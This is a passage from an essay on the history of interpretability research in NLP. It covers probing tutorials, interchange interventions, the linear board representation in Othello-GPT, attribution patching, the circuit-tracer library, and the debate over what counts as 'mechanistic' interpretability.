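The 2020 slides referred participants who wanted more to *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, a tutorial that Wallace, Gardner and Singh gave at EMNLP that November. It covered methods that explain one prediction at a time, grouped by the kind of cause they identify: parts of the input, general decision rules that the model follows, or examples in the training data. To find influential words, for instance, a researcher can delete each word in turn and see how the prediction changes, or compute a saliency map from the model's gradients. Probing appeared only in the introduction, as one of several other approaches.

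Wallace and colleagues listed evaluation as an open problem because nobody has a ground truth to check an explanation against. The control task at least gives probing a baseline, but a researcher with two conflicting saliency maps for the same sentence has nothing comparable.

Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and Facebook gave the next tutorial, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan et al., 2021), at NAACL 2021, the North American ACL conference. They recommended both 2020 tutorials as starting points and explained what theirs added. Work on representations, the main subject of the ACL tutorial, usually treated an activation vector as a whole and did not connect its findings to the cause of a prediction. Behavioural work examined predictions without tying them to input features or internal components. The new tutorial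 therefore spent 90 minutes on individual neurons, 60 on what causes a prediction, and then ten on combining the two. It also covered control tasks as a way to evaluate methods that look for important neurons.

Sajjad and colleagues used "causation" differently from the ACL tutorial. They counted behavioural studies as causation analysis, along with attribution methods that use gradients to score the importance of an input or a neuron. Belinkov reserved causal claims for experiments in which the researcher changes a representation and observes the effect. A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a very small change, so it can mislead about larger ones. A reader who moved from one tutorial to the other would have to check again what evidence supported a "causal" finding.

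### Circuits and patching enter the tutorials

Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) presented the tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability* at EACL, the European ACL conference, in Malta in March 2024. It included a half-hour lecture and a half-hour coding session on circuits, and taught the circuits framework, how to find circuits with causal interventions, and how to work out what their components do. Most of the presenters came from the BlackboxNLP community, including the workshop's co-founder Afra Alishahi.

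Mohebbi and colleagues described the tutorials of 2020 and 2021 as general and "model-agnostic" and presented their own as the next step, with methods that use the specific structure of Transformers. That description fits probing and challenge sets, which work on almost any network, but it fits Belinkov's section on interventions less well, because that section had already covered attention heads.

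Three months later, at NAACL 2024, Sarah Wiegreffe taught the section on Transformer internals in another tutorial, *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*. Wiegreffe (2024) introduced activation patching through Vig's nurse example, then showed how to score a patch on a factual question. The model gives the right answer, "Adriano Maleiane", a probability of 0.9. Corrupting the input lowers this to 0.01, a total effect of 0.89. Restoring one internal activation from the clean run raises the probability to 0.2, a gain of 0.19, or about 21% of the total effect.

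Each patch needs a separate run of the model, and testing activations one at a time assumes that they act independently. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small break this assumption. Wiegreffe also taught *path patching*, which gives researchers more precise control over which route through the network they measure.

Wiegreffe defined mechanistic interpretability as causal work that traces a computation through the whole network, and noted that most people use the term differently. She asked that a circuit be faithful and small, but left out completeness, one of the three criteria that Wang and colleagues had set. By "faithful" she meant a property that researchers can test, whereas Wallace and colleagues had used the word in 2020 for an explanation that was true to the model, without setting a test. On her closing slide, she listed the lack of standardised evaluation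 and benchmarks as a weakness of the field and asked how to unify work from its different communities. The 2020 proposal had included much the same complaint.

Machine learning conferences followed with tutorials in 2025. Yao and Rai (2025) based the *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* on a survey they had co-written and organised it as a roadmap for beginners. *Explain AI Models*, a NeurIPS tutorial the same year, divided interpretability between three communities. One attributes predictions to input features, another to training data, and the third, mechanistic interpretability, to components of the model. According to the abstract, the three differ more in perspective than in technique, since all rely on perturbations, gradients and local linear approximations. The tutorial does not list the NLP analysis community, which has done all three kinds of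 work.

By March 2026 the methods had spread to information retrieval, the study of search. Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff (2026) taught activation and path patching at ECIR, the field's European conference, in their *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Participants coded an activation patching experiment.

Belinkov, who was about to move to the Technion when he taught the 2020 tutorial, is the only named presenter with a post at an Israeli university, but the later courses included work from Israel. Mohebbi and colleagues covered a 2021 study by Mor Geva of Transformer feed-forward layers. Wiegreffe cited a method by Yanai Elazar for testing causally whether a model uses a property, and borrowed a slide from Shauli Ravfogel on removing a concept from a model's activations. Geva teaches interpretability at Tel Aviv University, where she and a colleague developed a graduate course, *Interpretability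 of Large Language Models*, around weekly papers and coding exercises.

The definition of a probe and the basic experiment behind activation patching have stayed the same since 2020, but the tutorials have categorised methods differently. Belinkov and colleagues separated structural from behavioural analysis, Mohebbi and colleagues separated general methods from Transformer-specific ones, and the NeurIPS presenters sorted methods by what they attribute a prediction to.

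### Did the tutorials change practice?

There is good evidence that the 2020 tutorial influenced other teachers. The presenters at NAACL 2021 and EACL 2024 both cited it and defined their own tutorials by contrast with it. The later tutorials are also used in university teaching. For example, Surya Ganguli's reading list for the Stanford course *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* includes the ICML tutorial.

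The evidence that the tutorial changed research practice is much weaker. Researchers do use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags by the same steps as the example above, and the 2026 safety review explains selectivity to mechanistic interpretability researchers. But both credit Hewitt and Liang, whose paper came out ten months before the tutorial and would have been read without it. Comparing how many probing papers reported a control before and after July 2020 would not separate the tutorial's influence from that paper's.

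Courses now routinely teach the distinction between probing and causal evidence. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, made it one of five objectives for an NLP lecture, and a course at Northeastern University introduces patching as a step from correlation to causation. These lecturers could have taken the idea from the tutorials, the original papers or the mechanistic literature, so the overlap in content is weak evidence of where they learned it.

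The 2020 tutorial ended with three open questions. Two of them, how to connect representations to decisions and how to make probing more causal, became central to the later courses on patching. The third was how to make the findings actionable, and Belinkov himself sees little progress on it. In a talk posted in November 2025, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, he argued that interpretability methods still concentrate on simple tasks and small models. According to the abstract of another of his talks, *AI Interpretability*, the research has "had little impact on shortcomings of these models".

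## Four workshop papers that carried methods between the communities

Four BlackboxNLP papers, published between 2020 and 2025, offer ways to link what a model represents to the decisions it makes. NLP researchers wrote the first, on swapping activations between sentences, and mechanistic interpretability researchers adopted its terminology. The other three came mostly from mechanistic interpretability researchers. All four methods were public before the workshop published them, so the workshop may deserve only part of the credit for their later use.

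### Comparing a model with an algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether a neural network can learn how negation interacts with the meanings of words. They worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees that another (the hypothesis) is true. For example, "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". Negation reverses the direction, so "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers". If "the children are not holding flowers" is the premise instead, the correct label is "neutral", because the children may still be holding some other plant.

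Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of 2,678 such pairs by taking sentences from an existing corpus and replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 pairs, the noun falls under a "not". A BERT model trained only on the original corpus labelled 94.4% of the pairs without negation correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, evidently because it ignored the "not". The original corpus had only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, but adding a second corpus with about 18,000 of them barely helped. After further training that included some of the new negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs with nouns it had not seen in this extra training, and it did almost as well on the original corpus as before.

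A simple algorithm would produce this behaviour:

1. Determine whether the premise's noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's noun.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the result.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is now "more specific", and "neutral" otherwise.

The result of step 1 is a *causal variable*, an intermediate quantity in a hypothesised algorithm. If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should hold this variable, and later layers should use it. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where the vector might be, three positions in each of BERT's 12 layers: the premise's noun, the hypothesis's noun and a special marker that opens the input. They tried probing first. Linear probes could read off the relation between the nouns, with high accuracy and selectivity, at 34 of the 36 places, so probing gave very little information about where the model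 uses that relation.

They therefore introduced the interchange intervention. It needs a *base* input *i*, a *source* input *j* and a location *L* in the network. The researcher runs the model on *i*, but replaces the vector at *L* with the one the model computes there on *j*, and records the new output. For example:

1. The base premise is "The three children are not holding plants", and the hypothesis has "flowers" instead. "Plants" is the more general word, "not" reverses this, and BERT should answer "entailment".
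2. The source is a pair with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, so here the premise has the more specific word. The researcher runs BERT on this pair and saves the third-layer vector at "dogs".
3. The researcher runs BERT on the base again, overwrites the third-layer vector at "flowers" with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. The algorithm predicts what should happen. With "more specific" in place of "more general", the "not" now leads to "neutral". If BERT changes its answer to "neutral", it has behaved as the algorithm would. If it still answers "entailment", the information it relies on must be somewhere else.

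The algorithm also predicts when nothing should happen. If the source has the same relation between its nouns as the base, the answer should stay the same, even though the words are different. A swap that merely disrupts the network would often fail this half of the test. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, a set of examples passes if, for every *i* and *j* in it,

Algorithm with variable(*i*) → variable(*j*), run on *i* = BERT with *L*(*i*) → *L*(*j*), run on *i*

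This comparison distinguishes their method from ordinary activation patching. Patching shows that a component affects the output, whereas their method requires the researcher to predict what each swap will do.

Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million runs, so Geiger and colleagues sampled swaps at each place, chose the most promising one (the third layer at the hypothesis's noun) and ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps there. BERT matched the algorithm on only part of the dataset. A search found four separate subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap had the predicted result. Together they make up about 9% of the data, which is why the paper's title includes the word "partially". The largest subset covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so BERT may have something like the algorithm for certain families of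 words.

Geiger and colleagues calculated that if each swap changed the answer at random, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. But this calculation assumes that the swaps are independent. Swaps between similar sentences would tend to have similar results whatever the mechanism, so subsets this large are probably much more likely to arise by chance than the figure implies. The failures outside the subsets are also hard to interpret. BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, and swapping whole vectors at one place would miss it in either case.

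Geiger and Potts were at Stanford, and Richardson was at the Allen Institute for AI. They built on probing studies and on the intervention work by Giulianelli and by Vig, so their paper clearly belongs to the NLP analysis community. By 2024, mechanistic researchers were using the term "interchange intervention" too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give it as another name for activation patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Zhang and Nanda (2024) do the same in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, but credit the technique to Vig's group. Neel Nanda co-wrote both guides, so they are not fully independent evidence. Used this way, the term no longer implies a comparison with an algorithm, as it originally did. Geiger's later work kept that comparison and developed the method into distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in a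 vector to swap.

### A probe with the wrong labels

Probing could not narrow down the location in BERT because probes succeeded almost everywhere. In a model of the board game Othello, a probe failed even though the information was there, because researchers had looked for it in the wrong form.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer on sequences of legal moves, given only as the names of the squares played, such as "A4". Probes with a hidden layer could still recover the position of the discs from the model's activations, while linear probes could not. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

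Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and changed the labels. The earlier probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues classified it as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly:

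| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and a linear probe on a model with random weights gets about 35%.

The reason lies in how the labels relate to each other. Suppose that the model has one direction for ownership, with the value *o* = +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose that another direction records whose turn it is, with *t* = +1 for Black and −1 for White. The colour of a disc then depends on both:

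| Turn | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (*t* = +1) | player to move (*o* = +1) | black |
| Black (*t* = +1) | opponent (*o* = −1) | white |
| White (*t* = −1) | player to move (*o* = +1) | white |
| White (*t* = −1) | opponent (*o* = −1) | black |

A disc is black when the product *o* × *t* is positive. A linear probe can't multiply its inputs, because it only computes a weighted sum, *ao* + *bt* + *c*, and classifies the disc as black if the sum is positive. The first and last rows require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which together imply *c* > 0. The two middle rows require −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0, which together imply *c* < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two directions nonlinearly, and a linear probe for ownership needs only *o*.

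This also explains why the linear probes for colour scored 75%. Over a full game, slightly more than half of the squares hold a disc on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

Coding by ownership makes sense for the model because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so the model can use one procedure to find legal moves on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who choose the labels may be "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Control tasks, which the tutorials taught, protect against a probe that learns too much by itself, but not against a poor choice of labels, which can make a simple representation look complicated or absent.

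To check that the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed the board it represented. They turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of gradient descent through their nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues ran both methods on 1,000 altered positions and counted errors, meaning illegal moves among the model's top predictions plus legal moves missing from them. Without any intervention, the predictions had 2.72 errors on average by the rules of the altered board. Adding the direction lowered this to 0.10, and the older method lowered it to 0.12. For erasing a disc, the averages were 0.02 with the newer method and 0.11 with the older one.

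The board directions do not explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler clues may be enough as the board fills up, because a larger share of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But changing the represented board also changed the predictions in this phase, so the model may use more than one circuit for the same task.

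The paper brought the two communities together more closely than its author list suggests. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, listed himself as independent, while Andrew Lee was at the University of Michigan and Martin Wattenberg was at Harvard. They took probing from the NLP literature and cited Belinkov's point that a probe shows only correlation. They preferred linear representations for a mechanistic reason. A Transformer's running state is the sum of its components' outputs, so researchers can split any linear reading of that state into a contribution from each component. They used this method to show that the first layer's attention heads supply most of the information about which squares are empty.

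Research on what models represent about their surroundings has drawn on the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that in deeper Othello models the linear encoding generally strengthens from layer to layer, and that intervening on it at certain layers changes the next move. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the result in a study of how language models represent space. Neither study belongs to only one of the two communities.

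### Replacing a patch with a gradient

Geiger and colleagues were able to test only one of 36 places exhaustively, and finding a whole circuit requires testing thousands of components. *Attribution patching* makes this feasible by estimating each patch's effect instead of running the patch.

The idea came from Anthropic. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it as an incomplete project that he began there and shares the credit with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. The derivation needs only the first step of a Taylor series. Let *m* be the output measure, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits, and let *a* be one activation in the run on the original sentence. The counterfactual sentence gives the same component the value *a*′. If everything else about the original run stays fixed, *m* is a function of that one activation, and the effect of patching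 is

*m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*)

To find this exactly, a researcher has to run the model again with *a*′ in place. But close to *a*, the function is almost a straight line, with a slope equal to the gradient of *m*:

*m*(*a*′) ≈ *m*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Subtracting *m*(*a*) from both sides gives the attribution score:

effect of the patch ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In a made-up example, a component's output is (1.0, 0.5) on the original sentence and (0.2, 0.9) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (2, −1). The change in activation is (−0.8, 0.4), so the estimated effect is −0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −2. The patch should lower the lead of "Mary" by about two logits.

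The approximation needs only three passes through the model. One forward pass on each sentence provides every *a* and every *a*′, and one backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, provides the gradient for every activation. Nanda compares this with exact patching on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model in the Mary-and-John study. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each of 100 word positions takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so the approximation requires about as much computation as four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less than exact patching. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch large parts of the model and then subdivide only the ones that matter.

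*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned this into a method for finding circuits by scoring the connections between components, called edges, instead of the components themselves. Scoring edges needs no extra passes through the model, because a component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs. A change in one output shifts that sum by the same amount, so a single gradient at the input is enough to score every incoming edge. The procedure, *edge attribution patching*, averages each edge's score over many pairs of sentences, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top *k* as the circuit.

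Syed and colleagues compared their method with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues had developed. ACDC goes through the network edge by edge, tests the removal of each one with an exact patch, and keeps the edges whose removal makes enough difference. Syed and colleagues checked both methods against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out, largely by hand, for three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. Their main measure was the area under a curve that plots correctly recovered edges against wrongly included ones. For a ranking, this area equals the chance that a random edge from the known circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it.

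Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks and on average. On the third, ACDC did better when it used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions move from the original ones. Attribution patching cannot use that measure because the divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. The starting point is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero.

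The result is odd because the method that uses less compute only approximates what ACDC measures exactly, and not especially well. On the documentation task, the *R*² between the exact and estimated effects was only 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the model's input embeddings. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one of these embedding activations from its original to its counterfactual value, the output measure rose and then levelled off, while the straight-line estimate kept rising.

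Ranking edges may require less precision than measuring them. The comparison may also have made the method look better than it is. The answer key consisted of circuits found by people, which Syed and colleagues describe as imperfect. A method that disagrees with one of these circuits may have found something that people missed. David Bau, whose laboratory at Northeastern University teaches both papers, values ACDC mainly for the idea that researchers can automate the search and grade it against known circuits. According to the lab's course page, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, this claim has "held up reasonably well", though Bau is less impressed by the algorithm's results. Syed and colleagues recommended combining the two methods by first discarding most edges with the approximation and then running ACDC on the rest. On the documentation task, this worked better than the approximation alone.

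The authors came from the mechanistic community. Aaquib Syed was an undergraduate at the University of Maryland, and Can Rager and Conmy listed themselves as independent. Their first prototype came out of a hackathon at ARENA, a training programme that also introduced them to interpretability. Other mechanistic researchers soon tested the approximation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study co-authored by Nanda, found two kinds of case in which it fails and proposed fixes for both. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the Taylor series, a second-order correction that allows for curvature.

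NLP researchers also adopted attribution patching. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov published a variant that, as *Unboxing the Black Box* explains, integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. It averages slopes along the path between the two activations instead of using the slope at one point, which deals with the levelling-off that Syed and colleagues had seen. This variant and the original were later compared on common data in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues, including Belinkov, Bau and Aaron Mueller, extended attribution patching from attention heads to features. The project page also lists a 2023 paper by Geiger among the work it builds on, so the project drew on both lines of research.

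### A library for tracing features

Finding a circuit of features was still difficult in practice. A researcher had to split the activations into features, find which ones mattered, display the result and test it, usually with separate tools. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that covers everything except training the networks that provide the features.

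Those networks are *transcoders*. A transcoder stands in for one of the model's feed-forward layers. It reads the layer's input *h* and predicts its output in two steps:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

predicted output = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The vector *z* is much longer than *h*, often 32 times or more, but training pushes nearly all its entries to zero. The function *f* keeps the entries from becoming negative. Each entry is a feature, and a person can guess its meaning by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Unlike transcoders, sparse autoencoders usually reconstruct their input activations.

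Given one prompt, the library works backwards from the model's most probable next words (up to ten). It computes the direct effect of each active feature and each input word on every later feature and on the output. These effects become the edge weights of a graph. Users remove the weak edges, group related features under a label, and then change the features' values to test whether the labels are right.

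Attribution patching is inexact because a Transformer is not a linear function. The library avoids this error by simplifying the model first, following a method that Emmanuel Ameisen and others at Anthropic published in 2025. It holds the attention patterns and the normalisation steps at the values they took on the prompt. With transcoders in place of the feed-forward layers, each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier features, so the gradient gives the exact effect. The effects are exact only for this simplified model. The graph usually can't show why an attention head attended to a particular word, because the library holds the attention patterns fixed. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and when much of the computation flows through them, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

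In one example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters, the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

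This reproduced an earlier finding by Anthropic in other models. Multipliers of −4 and 10 push the features far beyond their normal values, so the experiment shows that the features can control the answer but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use. An interchange intervention, which swaps in values from a real prompt, would be a stricter test.

Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam, and his three co-authors were at Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in its fellowship programme, mentored by Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. An NLP researcher thus helped turn an AI laboratory's method into a public tool. The workshop paper's main example is a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet", a test of subject-verb agreement like those NLP researchers had used on recurrent networks.

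The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. People who do not program can use it through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes the integration as joint work with Anthropic and the two fellows. In 2026 Neuronpedia announced that the library supported transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and listed an outside project that looks for recurring patterns in its graphs. The clearest signs of use so far therefore come from mechanistic researchers and toolmakers. NLP researchers usually want to explain a general ability, so some of the questions that Hanna and colleagues leave open will matter more to them, such as how to combine graphs for single prompts into an account of a whole task.

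### What the workshop added

All four contributions had an audience before they reached BlackboxNLP:

| Contribution | Earlier public version | BlackboxNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention (Geiger and colleagues) | preprint, April 2020 | 2020 |
| Board coded by player (Nanda and colleagues) | blog post; preprint, September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Edge attribution patching (Syed and colleagues) | preprint, October 2023; poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year | 2024 |
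| Library for tracing features (Hanna and colleagues) | open-source release by Anthropic | November 2025 |

The first follow-up to the Othello result came out before the workshop, so the workshop can't have prompted it. Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core experiments took about 20 hours, and he published them on his blog. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* built on that post and came out in October 2023, two months before the workshop in Singapore. The DeepMind study of attribution patching also came out first, in March 2024, and the edge version reached BlackboxNLP later that year. The library already had outside contributors when its paper was published.

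Later citations do not show which version of the Othello paper researchers read first. The 2025 study of spatial representations cites the preprint, while *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites the BlackboxNLP version. Researchers may cite one version after first reading another.

The interchange intervention is the workshop's strongest claim to having carried a method between the communities. BlackboxNLP accepted the work although Geiger and colleagues admitted that their method was "not yet formally grounded", and at a time when few other researchers were testing language models against explicit algorithms. But when Syed and colleagues list "interchange interventions" among the names for activation patching, they cite a 2021 paper that Geiger and Potts wrote with Hanson Lu and Thomas Icard. That later paper seems to have done more to spread the method than the workshop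 paper did.

For the other three, the workshop provided peer review, a permanent record and an audience of NLP researchers. It may also have helped people find collaborators. Belinkov, who co-edited the proceedings in all four years, has written papers with Geiger, Rager and Hanna. Hanna presented at the workshop in 2021, when Belinkov was an organiser, so the two may have met there. Their joint paper on attribution patching appeared at another conference.

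## The debate over the word "mechanistic" and the evidence of influence

By 2024 the two communities shared probes, patching and some co-authors, but even experienced researchers often could not say what made a study "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe took up the question in *Mechanistic?*, their paper at that year's BlackboxNLP workshop. They found four senses in use:

1. **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning the ways in which some internal values bring about others between input and output.
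2. **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights.
3. **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. **Broad cultural:** any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" excludes behavioural tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, and studies that only correlate activations with some property.

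### Applying the four senses

Two familiar studies show how the definitions work: Belinkov's probes of a translation network and Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence. These two cases alone can't separate the narrow technical sense from the narrow cultural one, because the circuit study satisfies both and the probing study neither. The last two rows of this table do separate them:

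| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov's probes of a translation network | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions in BERT | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features that mechanistic researchers label without any intervention (hypothetical) | no | yes | yes | yes |

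Geiger and colleagues came from NLP but tested a causal hypothesis about BERT, while the mechanistic researchers in the hypothetical study offer only correlations. A reader who sees either study labeled "mechanistic" learns little about its evidence unless the authors say which sense of the word they mean.

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires an explanation to cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early mechanistic work. The account of induction heads, for example, doesn't explain how a model recognises the repeating pattern in "ABABA" or turns what the heads retrieve into the prediction "B". Wang and colleagues' circuit comes closer to meeting the definition, but would probably fail too because it leaves the feed-forward layers unexplained.

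### How the word lost its technical meaning

Researchers early on defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, without specifying which methods were acceptable. Because reverse-engineering a network requires inspecting its internals, people gradually came to use the term for any such inspection. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a study that used activation patching to edit facts stored in a model. Chris Olah had originally contrasted mechanistic interpretability with saliency maps, but the distinction became less clear once mechanistic researchers adopted attribution patching, which also relies on gradients, as saliency maps do.

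Saphra and Wiegreffe call the confusion a historical accident. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but when its practitioners turned to language models, they were continuing work that NLP researchers had already begun. Few of them knew this, partly because machine learning researchers paid little attention to NLP. Saphra had earlier found that ICML 2020 papers were over three times as likely to cite CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as any ACL conference.

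The dispute became public in 2023, when more researchers in mechanistic interpretability began publishing at conferences. Belinkov complained on social media that a paper on controlling models through their representations ignored about five years of relevant work. Shauli Ravfogel made a similar complaint about another work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again".

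NLP researchers nevertheless began to use the label themselves. Students were eager to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions in grants for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe title this part of their history "We are all mechanistic now", but they doubt that a common label has united the communities. They think it hides a division that still leads people to duplicate each other's work.

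BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to bridge that division at the 2023 workshop with a panel that included mechanistic researchers. Nanda conceded there that his community was engaging more with machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues. ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it has since dropped, had also discouraged submissions.

This history is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly qualitative. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on social media posts, their knowledge of who worked with whom, and a classification of papers by the lead authors' networks. They do not count how often each community cites the other, so readers can't tell how large the gap between them was or whether it was closing.

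### Defining mechanisms by cause and effect

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), with Belinkov as senior author, proposed a causal framework for the field two months before *Mechanistic?* came out. It defines a mechanism as a chain from a cause to an effect, and a *mediator* as anything in between that passes the influence on. When a model refuses a user's request, for example, the mediator might be an internal representation of toxicity, or merely a sign that the request mentions a particular demographic group. Either would produce the same refusal, but the model would generalise much better in the first case.

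To measure a mediator's importance, researchers compute its *indirect effect*:

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *m* is a measure of the output, and *z* is the mediator, whose natural value on this input is *z*₁. "Do" means that the researcher sets the mediator to another value, *z*₂, instead of letting the network compute it. In an invented example, "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 logits, and overwriting one attention head reduces the lead to 1.5. The head's indirect effect is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 logits. This is activation patching described in the terms of causal inference, with the opposite sign from the patching effect in the derivation of attribution patching.

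Mueller and colleagues sort the literature by type of mediator, because this choice limits what a study can find:

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | there are few to test | combines many features and functions |
| Neuron | researchers can test each one | often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | there are few, and they connect different words | can have several functions, and others may compensate for its loss |
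| Direction or subspace | can correspond to a single concept | there are infinitely many, so researchers have to train something to find it |

A set of neurons might represent a concept better than one neuron, but *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets, far too many to test. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a mediator according to the purpose of the study. Attention heads or layers may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know where a behaviour arises. To test a hypothesis about an algorithm, a researcher can search for a subspace that holds one of the algorithm's variables. A researcher without a hypothesis can start with sparse autoencoders, although the model may not use the features they find.

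By this standard, a probe only finds candidates, which researchers still have to test by intervening, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did in the Othello model.

Causal and mechanistic interpretability only partly overlap. Sparse autoencoders are common in mechanistic work, but training one produces only correlational evidence. LIME, an older NLP and machine learning method, is causal because it changes parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes, but it doesn't examine the model's internals.

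### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The journal *Computational Linguistics* published a revised version of the survey in March 2026. The 2024 subtitle used the term "causal interpretability", while the new one uses "mechanistic interpretability for NLP". The change fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of NLP researchers adopting the "mechanistic" label, though it may also have been meant to reach a wider audience.

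The published version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability in two ways. The main text equates it with extracting causal graphs of how a model produces its output. A footnote citing Saphra and Wiegreffe includes any study that tries to understand, explain or modify behaviour by examining internal components. Belinkov's translation probes fit only the footnote's definition.

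A better solution, in another footnote, is to use two labels. A study is mechanistic if it examines the model's components or representations, and causal if it intervenes on inputs or representations. Wang and colleagues' study is then both, while the translation probes are only mechanistic. The labels describe what the researchers examined and what kind of evidence they have, and don't depend on their social circle.

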